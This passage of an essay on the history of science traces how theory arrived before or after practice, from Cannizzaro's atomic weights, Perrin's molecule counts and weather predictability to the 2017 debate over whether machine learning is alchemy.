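By the 1850s there was considerable confusion over chemical formulas. August Kekulé, who had the idea for an international congress, listed 19 formulas for acetic acid in an 1861 textbook. Some chemists mixed two ways of counting atoms, writing water as HO with a weight of 9 and ammonia as H₃N with a weight of 17.

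The congress met in Karlsruhe from 3 to 5 September 1860. *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe* (Wurtz, 1929) gives the attendance as 140. The French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who chaired the last session, warned that the confusion threatened teaching and even the reliability of industrial work. He said that twenty years earlier everyone had relied on a single table of atomic weights, and that nothing had replaced it.

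Stanislao Cannizzaro, a professor from Genoa, had published a solution two years earlier, based on Avogadro's idea that equal volumes of gas hold equal numbers of molecules. If so, a gas 16 times as dense as hydrogen has molecules 16 times as heavy. Cannizzaro took half a hydrogen molecule as his unit of weight, as *From Alchemy to Chemistry* explains. Chemical analysis then shows how much of each element a molecule contains. The table uses rounded modern figures.

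| Gas | Weight of one molecule | Oxygen in it | Carbon in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Carbon monoxide | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Carbon dioxide | 44 | 32 | 12 |
| Methane | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Ethylene | 28 | 0 | 24 |

The amounts of oxygen in each molecule are multiples of 16, and the amounts of carbon are multiples of 12. These are therefore the weights of the atoms, unless someone finds a gas whose molecules contain a smaller amount of either element. Steam contains 16 of oxygen and 2 of hydrogen, so water is H₂O.

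Cannizzaro complained at Karlsruhe that there were now two chemistries, one for organic and one for inorganic substances, in which the same compound could have different formulas. Others objected that a vote could not settle a scientific question. One chemist promised to use the new weights in his own papers but thought it too early to teach them. The congress ended with only a wish that chemists should put a bar through the symbols of elements whose weights had doubled.

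But the participants took Cannizzaro's pamphlet home. The German chemist Lothar Meyer later wrote that as he read it "the scales fell from my eyes", according to KIT, the technical university in Karlsruhe. Within a few years most chemists had accepted its argument. They could have made almost all of that argument in the 1830s, but they had been slow to clarify their concepts, and having more time and data had not been enough.

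### An element before its discovery

Dmitri Mendeleev was also at Karlsruhe, and the new atomic weights let him see a pattern that the old ones had hidden. Potassium, rubidium and caesium weigh 39, 85 and 133. Calcium, strontium and barium, which form another family, weigh 40, 87 and 137, so each is slightly heavier than its counterpart in the first family. The old weights for the second family were 20, 43.5 and 68.5, which did not show this pattern.

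Mendeleev arranged all the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties kept recurring. He left gaps where the pattern implied elements that nobody had seen. *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871) described what should fill some of these gaps. One element belonged below aluminium, between zinc (atomic weight 65) and arsenic (75), and he gave it a weight of about 68. He estimated its density from its atomic volume, which is atomic weight divided by density. Zinc's atomic volume is 9 and arsenic's is 14, so he took the midpoint, 11.5, and divided 68 by it to get a density of about 6.

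Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the element in 1875 and named it gallium.

| | Mendeleev, 1871 | Gallium, modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | about 6.0 | 5.91 |

Lecoq first measured the density as 4.7, then repeated the work with purer metal and got 5.9. According to Linda Hall Library's *Paul Emile Lecoq de Boisbaudran*, the prediction had been more accurate than his first measurement, which did not please laboratory chemists.

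In a London lecture in 1889, Mendeleev reported that chemists had found three of the elements he had predicted. He also admitted that he did not understand why the periodic law held. The law described the elements without explaining what went on inside them, much as a formula for training speed may hold even though nobody can derive it.

Such a law can also mislead. The pattern required tellurium to be lighter than iodine, and Mendeleev told his audience that a new measurement of 125 had confirmed this. Tellurium is actually heavier, with a modern value of 127.6 against 126.9 for iodine. Henry Moseley showed in 1913 that the order of the elements follows the charge of the nucleus. Weight usually rises with charge, but not for this pair. Without a theory of the atom, Mendeleev could not have known where his rule would fail.

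### Counting grains in water

Many chemists used the idea of atoms without believing that atoms existed. Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science* describes Dalton's pictures and wooden balls as teaching aids that few took literally. Some leading scientists rejected atoms altogether, including Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, and the physicists Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach. The success of thermodynamics encouraged them because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, it let scientists treat many thermal and chemical phenomena without assuming any underlying structure.

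Jean Perrin, a physical chemist in Paris, changed this between 1908 and 1913. He started from the fact that air gets thinner with height. Gravity pulls its molecules down while their constant motion scatters them, and at a fixed temperature the density halves about every 6 kilometres. Heavier particles should thin out over a shorter distance. Perrin made tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow plant resin, let them settle in water, and counted them through a microscope at four heights 30 thousandths of a millimetre apart. For every 100 grains at the lowest level, he found 47, 22.6 and 12 at the levels above.

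The number of grains roughly halved at each step of 30 thousandths of a millimetre, just as the density of air does over 6 kilometres. The second distance is about 200 million times the first, so a grain's weight, less the water's buoyancy, is about 200 million times that of an average air molecule. Perrin could work out the weight of a grain from its size and density, which gave him the weight of a molecule and then the number of molecules in two grams of hydrogen. He got about 7 × 10²³, compared with the modern figure of 6.02 × 10²³.

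Albert Einstein had worked out in 1905 how far suspended grains should wander as molecules jostle them, and Perrin's measurements of this wandering gave nearly the same number. So did methods based on the blue of the sky, radioactivity and the light from hot bodies. The results Perrin collected ranged from about 6 to 7.5 × 10²³. It would be very odd for such different phenomena to agree if there were no molecules to count.

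In *Outlines of General Chemistry*, Ostwald (1912) wrote that he was convinced there was now "experimental evidence of the discrete or grained nature of matter". He credited his change of mind to physical measurements by Perrin and by J. J. Thomson, who had counted electrically charged particles in gases. He still held that the laws of combining weights worked just as well without atoms, and he was right that chemists had used those laws for a century while doubting atomic theory.

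### No gold from lead

Many alchemists had wanted above all to turn lead into gold, and Dalton's theory ruled this out. He wrote in 1808 that chemical change only separates particles and joins them again, and that trying to create or destroy a particle of hydrogen this way would be like trying to "introduce a new planet into the solar system". If lead and gold consist of different atoms, heating, dissolving or distilling lead cannot turn it into gold.

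In 1808 the belief that one element could not be turned into another was still an assumption, based on the failure of every attempt so far. Physicists explained those failures in the twentieth century. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines whether it is gold or lead. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons outside the nucleus, and involve roughly a million times less energy than it takes to alter the nucleus itself. Turning one element into another is therefore impossible only by chemical means. In 1941 physicists at Harvard made small amounts of radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons.

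A science can mature without delivering everything its founders hoped for, though people who expect a young science to mature often assume otherwise. Chemistry matured and delivered dyes, drugs and fertilisers in large quantities, but one of its founding hopes proved impossible to fulfil. The same could happen in deep learning, where a successful theory might well show that some of the explanations people now want do not exist.

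### Laws that nobody could solve

Perrin's measurements showed that atoms exist, but not why they combine as they do. Physicists found the answer in quantum mechanics in the 1920s. In April 1929 Paul Dirac, one of its creators, wrote that the laws underlying all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation (passage reproduced by the University of Rochester).

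Electrons repel each other, so one cannot treat them one at a time. The equation describes them all with a single function that depends on three coordinates for each electron. Recording this function at just ten values of each coordinate would take a million numbers for helium, which has two electrons and therefore six coordinates. A water molecule has ten electrons and thirty coordinates, so it would take 10³⁰ numbers.

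There is now evidence that no method, even one that avoids this table, works quickly in every case. To predict a molecule's shape and how it will react, chemists need the lowest energy its electrons can have. They usually build the electrons' states from a fixed list of simpler functions, called a basis. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves that, for a given number of electrons in a given electric field, deciding whether the lowest energy in such a basis is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one is QMA-complete. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, the class of search problems whose answers can be checked quickly, and QMA-complete problems are the hardest in QMA. They are all NP-hard, and most experts expect that even a quantum computer could not solve them quickly in every case.

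The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the molecules chemists care about are hard. The proof encodes a hard problem in the choice of basis, and the paper leaves open whether the problem stays hard with a complete basis. In practice, chemists calculate a great deal. Many use density functional theory, which replaces the huge function with the density of electrons at each point in space, and so needs only three coordinates. The exact theory contains a term that nobody knows how to compute efficiently, so researchers have devised hundreds of approximations to it. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete, 2013) proves that the problem remains NP-complete in the worst case even after an approximation of this kind. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) describes general, provably efficient methods as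 unlikely, but reports that methods without such guarantees often give useful answers.

Anyone with a neural network's weights is already in Dirac's position, knowing all the rules but not what follows from them. Chemists made a lot of progress from that position because they often need only a few numbers, such as an energy or a bond length, and can check them in a laboratory. It is less clear which few numbers would count as understanding a chatbot. Even chemists, whose approximations have worked so well, have not found a fast, exact method for molecules in general in the nearly one hundred years since 1929.

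## Other fields, 1846 to the present: late theory, partial theory and proven limits

People cite steam and chemistry because theory eventually arrived, 138 years after Newcomen's engine and about a century after Dalton's book. But examples selected for their late theories can't show how often theory eventually arrives. A fairer test also includes fields where theory came quickly, fields where it is still missing or incomplete, and fields where it came before anyone had built anything.

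| Artefact or practice | Theory | Gap | What the theory delivered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered aeroplane, 1903 | Kutta 1902, Joukowski 1906, Prandtl 1918 | About 15 years to a theory of whole wings | Lift and much of the drag, from a wing's shape | Stalling, details of turbulent flow |
| Aspirin, on sale from 1899 | Vane, 1971 | 72 years | Why one drug eases pain, fever and swelling | Harm from some later drugs based on it |
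| General anaesthesia, 1846 | Partial | 180 years so far | Where some of the drugs act | How they remove consciousness |
| Turbulent flow in pipes, studied by Reynolds in 1883 | Equations 1845, Kolmogorov's law 1941 | No complete theory | Regularities in the averages | Friction in a given pipe without measurement or vast computation |
| Public weather forecasts, 1861 | Bjerknes's plan to forecast from equations 1904, Lorenz's limit 1969 | 43 years to the plan, 108 to the limit | Useful forecasts and climate averages | Daily detail months ahead |
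| Radio, 1895 | Maxwell, 1865 | Theory 30 years earlier | The existence and speed of the waves | Why signals crossed the Atlantic |
| Nuclear reactor, 1942 | Fission explained, 1939 | Theory 3 years earlier | Conditions for a chain reaction | A waste product that stopped a reactor |
| Laser, 1960 | Einstein, 1917 | Theory 43 years earlier | The principle | A working design |

### Flight

The Wright brothers had no theory of lift. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They also found that a standard figure for air pressure was about 50 per cent too high. The figure went back to John Smeaton, the engineer who measured the Newcastle engines.

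Martin Kutta in Germany published a calculation of lift in 1902, a year before the Wrights flew under power, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia gave the general formula in 1906. Air moves faster over a wing than under it. One can measure the difference by following a closed loop around the wing and adding up the air's speed along it, which gives a quantity called the circulation, Γ. If the air has density ρ and the wing moves through it at speed V, then each metre of wing has a lift of

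ρ × V × Γ

Kutta and Joukowski found Γ by assuming that air leaves the sharp rear edge of the wing smoothly. For a thin, flat wing of width c, tilted at a small angle α, the lift per metre is then πρcV² sin α, so doubling the speed quadruples the lift.

The calculation treats air as frictionless, even though lift depends on friction. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) points out that a fluid can hold up a wing only if it has some viscosity, however slight. Ludwig Prandtl resolved this in 1904 by showing that friction matters in a thin layer of air next to the wing and can usually be ignored outside it. By 1918 he had a theory for wings of finite length, which showed that lift itself causes drag and that long, narrow wings have less of this drag. Designers could now compare wings on paper, but they still needed wind tunnels to find out when a wing would stall.

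The theory of flight came quickly, partly because the equations of fluid motion were already almost sixty years old when the Wrights flew.

### Aspirin and anaesthesia

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 John Vane, a pharmacologist in London, added it to an extract of guinea-pig lung that makes prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. The more aspirin he added, the less prostaglandin the extract made. This explained why aspirin reduces all three, and why it can make the stomach bleed, since prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining.

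Aspirin permanently disables the enzyme that starts the production of prostaglandins. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, cannot make more of the enzyme, so a small daily dose is enough to make clots less likely. Drug companies used the theory to design painkillers that would not harm the stomach. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

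Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since 1846, when the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether in Boston. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil are stronger. The rule works over a wide range. For example, halothane is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide, and patients need roughly 1/140 as much of it. Many researchers concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells.

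In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also block a firefly protein in a test tube with no fat present, and that stronger anaesthetics block it at lower doses. The rule therefore fitted proteins as well as membranes, and eighty years of accurate predictions had not shown whether anaesthetics work by acting on one or the other.

Most research since then has concentrated on proteins. The injected drugs propofol and etomidate strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. Mice with one altered building block in a GABA receptor are much harder to anaesthetise with either drug, and since 2020 researchers have had detailed images of where both drugs attach. Ketamine and xenon act mainly on other receptors, and inhaled anaesthetics such as isoflurane affect many proteins at once. Researchers have not agreed on how these effects end consciousness.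 Anaesthesia has still become far safer, largely through better monitoring, equipment and training.

### Theory before the machine

James Clerk Maxwell's equations of 1865 implied that electric waves could travel through space at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending messages with them by 1895. Albert Einstein worked out in 1917 that light can make an atom emit more light of the same kind. Lasers rely on this effect, but Theodore Maiman did not build the first one until 1960.

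The nuclear reactor followed its theory much faster. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained fission in 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942, after calculating how big it had to be.

These cases show that theory does not always come after the artefact, but the theories were incomplete. Many physicists expected the curve of the Earth to block Marconi's signals, yet in 1901 he reported receiving one across the Atlantic. Physicists confirmed in 1924 that a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere reflects radio waves. In 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down soon after starting because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. It recovered only because the engineers had left room for extra fuel.

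### Turbulence

Scientists have had the equations for ordinary fluids, the Navier–Stokes equations, since 1845. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds let a thread of dye into water flowing through a glass pipe. At low speeds the thread stayed straight, but at higher speeds it broke up into eddies. He found that the onset of this turbulence depends on a single number, the speed times the pipe's width times the fluid's density, divided by the fluid's viscosity. In an ordinary pipe, turbulence usually begins when this number is somewhere above 2,000.

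In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break into smaller ones and pass their energy down until friction turns it into heat. From this, Andrei Kolmogorov derived in 1941 that the typical speed of an eddy grows as the cube root of its size, so an eddy an eighth as wide moves half as fast. Experiments agree well with this, apart from small corrections.

But engineers who want to know how much pressure is needed to push water through a rough pipe still use charts based on measurements. In principle, they could solve the equations on a computer, following every eddy, but the number of points required grows roughly as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number. For an aircraft wing, the Reynolds number is around 10 million, so the calculation would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ points. As Dirac said of chemistry, the laws are known but the equations are too complicated to solve.

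### Why small errors grow

Weather forecasters use much the same equations, and the theory also implies a limit on how far ahead they can predict. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz studied three equations that roughly describe a fluid heated from below. Nothing in them is random, but two solutions that start very close together end up far apart.

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, illustrated this with a simple rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below a half, the rule doubles it. Otherwise, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. Applied repeatedly starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.796, 0.408, 0.816, 0.368, 0.736, 0.528. The difference doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.128 after seven steps, and the two sequences soon stop resembling each other.

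Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Lorenz concluded that nobody can forecast the distant future in detail without knowing the present exactly. But his results did not show how far ahead that limit lay, and he wrote that "conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries".

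In this model one can still forecast as far ahead as one likes by measuring accurately enough. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere is worse, and that below a certain point, reducing the error gains no more time. Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains the idea with a forecasting model that divides the air into boxes. Suppose it forecasts storms well for 7 days, and its only fault is that it treats the air inside each box as uniform. A bigger computer allows boxes half the size. The remaining errors are now in smaller eddies, where errors grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the smaller boxes add only 3.5 days, the next halving adds 1.75, and so on:

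7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would not extend the forecast past 14 days. Palmer chose these numbers for simplicity. Kolmogorov's law implies that an eddy half the size turns over in 0.63 of the time, and the series 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … adds up to a finite number, about 2.7. If small eddies had much less energy than they do, they would turn no faster than big ones. Every halving would then add as much time as the last, and there would be no limit. The limit therefore depends on how much energy the atmosphere's small eddies have. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether it follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations.

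### The two-week estimate

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from there.

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, used another argument to estimate that weather can be forecast at most "a few weeks" ahead. Errors in the smallest features reach their full size within a fraction of a day, and after a day or so they cause an error of about one degree in large-scale temperatures. That error then doubles roughly every three days, so at that rate it would reach eight degrees after another nine days. But growth slows as errors get large, and eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic state of the atmosphere chosen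 at random.

In more recent experiments with physics-based models, summarised by Vonich and Hakim, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Two weeks is therefore a rough, unproven estimate that depends on the model.

### Averages are easier

Predicting whether the thousandth number in Lorenz's sequence will be above or below a half requires knowing the starting number to about 300 decimal places. But for almost every starting number, the average of the sequence converges to a half.

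Climate is an average of this sort. In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two problems. One is to predict whether next winter will be colder than usual, for which the present state of the oceans and atmosphere matters. The other is to work out how the statistics of the weather would change if carbon dioxide doubled, which does not require predicting the sequence of daily weather.

Climate scientists have a good record on the second problem. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten projections agreed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for the actual changes in carbon dioxide and other influences on the climate. Simon and colleagues hope to find similar averages in the theory of training.

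Lorenz warned that even climate averages may drift for years without any outside cause, which makes it harder to pick out a change due to carbon dioxide. Slow changes can also help forecasters. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, lists El Niño and unusual sea temperatures among the things that make some forecasts possible well beyond two weeks.

### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 found

Neural networks now rival the best physics-based models at forecasting weather up to about two weeks ahead, after training on only about 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues recall in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that experts once doubted this could work, and that one estimate put the data needed at 10³⁰ years. That estimate applied only to forecasting by searching the past for weather almost identical to today's, though it had looked like an argument against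 all forecasting from data. Networks learn differently, and can apply what happened in one region to similar events elsewhere.

Vonich and Hakim used a network called GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They applied the usual training procedure to the forecast's starting conditions instead of the network's weights. They ran 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, compared each one with what had happened, and adjusted its starting temperatures, winds and humidity to make it fit better. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average. For a smaller set of 61 dates, they fitted the forecasts over 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure and retained some skill to 33 days.

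No forecaster could have done this at the time, because it required knowledge of the future. The method also adjusts roughly ten million numbers for each forecast, so it can compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting weather to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Some of the improvement therefore came from more accurate starting weather, but much of it was specific to GraphCast.

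They suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had given some independent support for this. Their study of two winter storms suggested that errors in large features may often be what limits a forecast. But GraphCast may not be reliable for testing this, because it does not show the very fast early growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports the same fault in four recent networks.

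The reason, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that weather records leave out small, fast motions, so networks learn the average effect of these motions without the errors they cause. They tested this on a set of equations, also by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no fast growth of errors. Networks given everything behaved much more like the true equations, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward by 24 hours and by one hour, showed the same pattern. Forecasts made in 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days and those made in one-hour steps for 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in the one-hour forecasts. A network can therefore forecast better because it is a less faithful copy of the atmosphere,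 which makes it hard to use as evidence about the limits of predicting the atmosphere.

In October 2026 a team from MIT and Microsoft reported progress in forecasting weather two to six weeks ahead. They added a neural network to ECMWF's physics-based model to correct its typical mistakes. This doubled accuracy in that range and consistently beat forecasts based on the long-term average, according to *氣象預報可在六週前 AI突破混沌理論極限* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) presents the result as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. But forecasts at this range usually give averages over a week or more, and Lorenz himself expected averages to stay predictable for longer than daily weather. Farmers could use such a forecast to choose when to harvest, though it would not tell them which afternoon will be dry.

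Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth estimate a much higher limit for weather prediction, 129 days, plus or minus 7. As SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather* explains, they assume perfect knowledge of the atmosphere and its laws, and estimate how long sunlight takes to replace the atmosphere's energy and bring in unpredictable quantum effects. Their result does not refute Lorenz's limit, which applies when knowledge is slightly imperfect. Zhang's more serious objection to the older estimates is that nobody has observed how errors much smaller than today's grow.

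None of these studies produced a detailed daily forecast, made in advance, that stayed accurate for a month. The case for some limit on how far ahead such forecasts can reach remains strong, but that limit in days is less certain than textbooks suggest.

### What historians of technology conclude

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued in 1965 that new technology grows mainly out of older technology, and new science out of older science, with only loose contact between them. He later emphasised instruments as the main link, since a new instrument can lead to new work in both. If he was right, science and technology don't have to develop in a fixed order.

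In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer at Stanford, describes how engineers manage without a theory. One case is a long series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford in 1916. No theory could reliably predict how a propeller would perform, so they varied its shape systematically, measured each model in a wind tunnel, and published the results for designers to use. Vincenti regards this as engineering knowledge in its own right. Researchers who tune neural networks by running many versions use a similar method.

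Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, came from mechanical tinkering and needed no scientific principle. But as Econlib explains, know-how can stop advancing if nobody understands why a technique works. According to the Nobel Prize's page *Joel Mokyr* (2025), his main finding is that innovations keep leading to further innovations only when people also have scientific explanations for them.

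Mokyr calls the knowledge behind a technique its epistemic base, and thinks a technique with a narrow base is hard to improve or adapt. Nicolas Appert, for example, published his method of canning food in 1810 after years of trial and error, without knowing that microbes spoil food. Canners could copy him, but when a batch went bad they had little idea why. In the 1890s Samuel Prescott and William Underwood traced such failures to bacteria that survived the heating, and measured how long cans had to stay hot to kill them.

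If Mokyr is right, people who build neural networks without knowing why training works should eventually run short of ways to improve them. But cheap, fast experiments can delay this for a long time, as the Cornish engine builders showed.

### The fields missing from the list

Lists of theories that came late omit discoveries that still have no accepted theory. Aspirin, for example, appears in histories of science as a solved puzzle, but paracetamol rarely appears at all. Doctors first used paracetamol in the 1890s, for the same pains and fevers as aspirin, and pharmacologists still disagree about how it works. Doctors have given lithium for mania since 1949 without an agreed explanation of its effect. Since 1986, physicists have studied copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and they still have no accepted theory of them.

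Leaving out the unfinished fields makes theories look more certain and quicker to arrive than they are. The average wait includes aspirin's 72 years but not anaesthesia's 180, because anaesthesia's final figure is still unknown. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. They record those patients as having survived at least as long as they have so far, since leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. If we treat the unfinished fields the same way, we cannot say how long a theory usually takes or whether one usually arrives.

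A long wait for a theory is weak evidence that a thing cannot be understood, as people who favour the youth explanation can point out. In 1970 aspirin had gone unexplained for 71 years, and a sceptic could have listed it beside anaesthesia. Vane published the experiment that explained it a year later. The steam engine had gone unexplained for even longer when Clausius wrote his paper.

But one can say this of any field, however long it has been stuck, so it is more informative to ask whether the unexplained part is shrinking. Anaesthesia researchers have made a good deal of progress on which proteins the drugs act on, and much less on how consciousness stops. Besides a long run of failures, meteorologists who doubt that anyone will forecast next month's daily weather can point to a mechanism, the rapid growth of small errors, which they can test in their models. The intractability explanation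 needs a similar argument about neural networks, because their short history can't establish it.

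## The dispute over whether machine learning is alchemy, 2017 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers have argued over precedents like these since December 2017. At NIPS, then the field's best-known conference, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award for a paper that had proved valuable over ten years. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

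The winning paper's method has a good deal of theory behind it. The weights into the hidden units are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights into the output. The error therefore has no false low points where training could get stuck, and Rahimi and Recht proved how closely the method matches an older, slower one. By 2017 deep networks, which train every layer and lack such proofs, had overtaken it on most tasks.

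### What Rahimi complained of

Rahimi meant the word only partly as an insult. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he wrote that alchemy worked and credited alchemists with medicines, dyes and glass-making, though they also believed leeches could treat illness. In the speech he said alchemy was fine for photo-sharing software. But researchers were now building systems for healthcare and public debate, and he wanted these to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports.

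One of his examples came from a colleague named Boris. The error rate of Boris's network rose from under 25 per cent to 99.97 per cent after another team changed how TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, rounded certain numbers.

The cause turned out to be simple. Boris was using Adam, a popular training rule that sets the step size for each weight with the help of a running average, v:

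v ← 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

Here g measures how steeply the error changes with that weight. The new procedure rounded 0.999 to 1. This can happen in a format with only eight binary digits, where the nearest available values are about 0.996 and 1. Cutting off the surplus digits would give 0.996 instead. When 0.999 becomes 1, the average stays at its starting value of zero, and Adam divides by zero.

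In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug and less serious than two other cases they had shown. In those cases, changing only the order in which the computer added numbers had led training to a very different solution. Order matters because computers store a limited number of digits. In a common format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Training involves a huge number of these sums, and each step starts from the result of the last. *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks and get the same results?* (2022) warns that every calculation can change the outcome.

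Networks from two training runs may make equally few mistakes even if their weights differ. The sensitivity of the weights is therefore a bigger problem for explaining a particular network than for a theory of average behavior across runs.

Rahimi also showed a simple network with two layers and no ReLUs. Ordinary training reduced its error quickly, then almost stopped improving it before reaching a minimum. A colleague objected that the task was lopsided, since the function to be learned magnified some combinations of inputs 10²⁰ times more than others. Rahimi and Recht tried again with a ratio of 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

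They thought researchers credited the usual training procedure with powers it doesn't have. People adjust a network's design until this procedure can train it, so the designs that survive are those that suit the procedure. A method that reduces training error faster can then do worse on new data.

Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, and theorems simple enough to be widely understood. They did not ask anyone to slow down or to stop using methods that lack a theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching. In his view, experienced researchers couldn't pass on their intuitions because they talked about whole models rather than small building blocks, so their work looked like magic to newcomers.

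In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed routine checks, such as removing the parts of a new program one at a time to see which of them matter. Other researchers had done this with a leading translation program, and it translated better after they removed most of its complicated parts.

### What researchers learned about batch normalisation

Rahimi's other main example was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015. Training usually processes examples in batches. For each unit, the method takes the totals from all the examples in a batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four examples give totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies each result by one number and adds another,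 both learned in training.

With batch normalisation, one image classifier matched its earlier accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that training is slow because every change to an early layer alters the inputs to later layers, which have to keep readjusting, and that batch normalisation speeds it up by keeping those inputs steadier. They called the changes in the inputs "internal covariate shift". Rahimi asked for evidence that the method reduces this shift and that reducing it speeds up training. He had also meant to say how well the method works, but stage fright made him forget the sentence.

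In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT ran the kind of experiment he had asked for. They added random noise after each normalisation. The noise's average and spread changed at every step, so later layers received less steady inputs than in an ordinary network. Training was still almost as fast as with normal batch normalisation, and faster than without it, so steadier inputs could not be the main reason batch normalisation helps. They proposed that it makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so longer training steps are safe.

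Another effect is easy to prove. If all the weights into a unit become ten times larger, its totals become 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the normalised results stay the same. A step of a given length then changes the results less, so learning automatically slows as the weights grow. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that this makes training much less sensitive to the choice of learning rate.

In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues proved that in very deep networks of a plain design, batch normalisation makes the error extremely steep at the start of training, which is hard to reconcile with a general smoothing effect. Most deep networks avoid this problem with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. In 2020 Soham De and Samuel Smith found that batch normalisation in these networks weakens each layer's contribution relative to the shortcut, so a deep network initially behaves like a shallow one. Building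 on this, Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind designed image classifiers in 2021 that did not use batch normalisation and matched the best existing ones.

This modestly supports the view that deep learning is poorly understood because the science is young. Researchers rejected a popular explanation within three years and learned enough to build a substitute within six. However, they have several partial explanations and have not agreed on how much each effect matters in a given network.

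### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, replied the day after the speech in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and will not take on a complex one until it matters in practice. He likened Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

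He gave five examples. All of them also had some theory behind them, or acquired it very quickly.

| Artefact | Theory that LeCun says followed | Other relevant theory |
|---|---|---|
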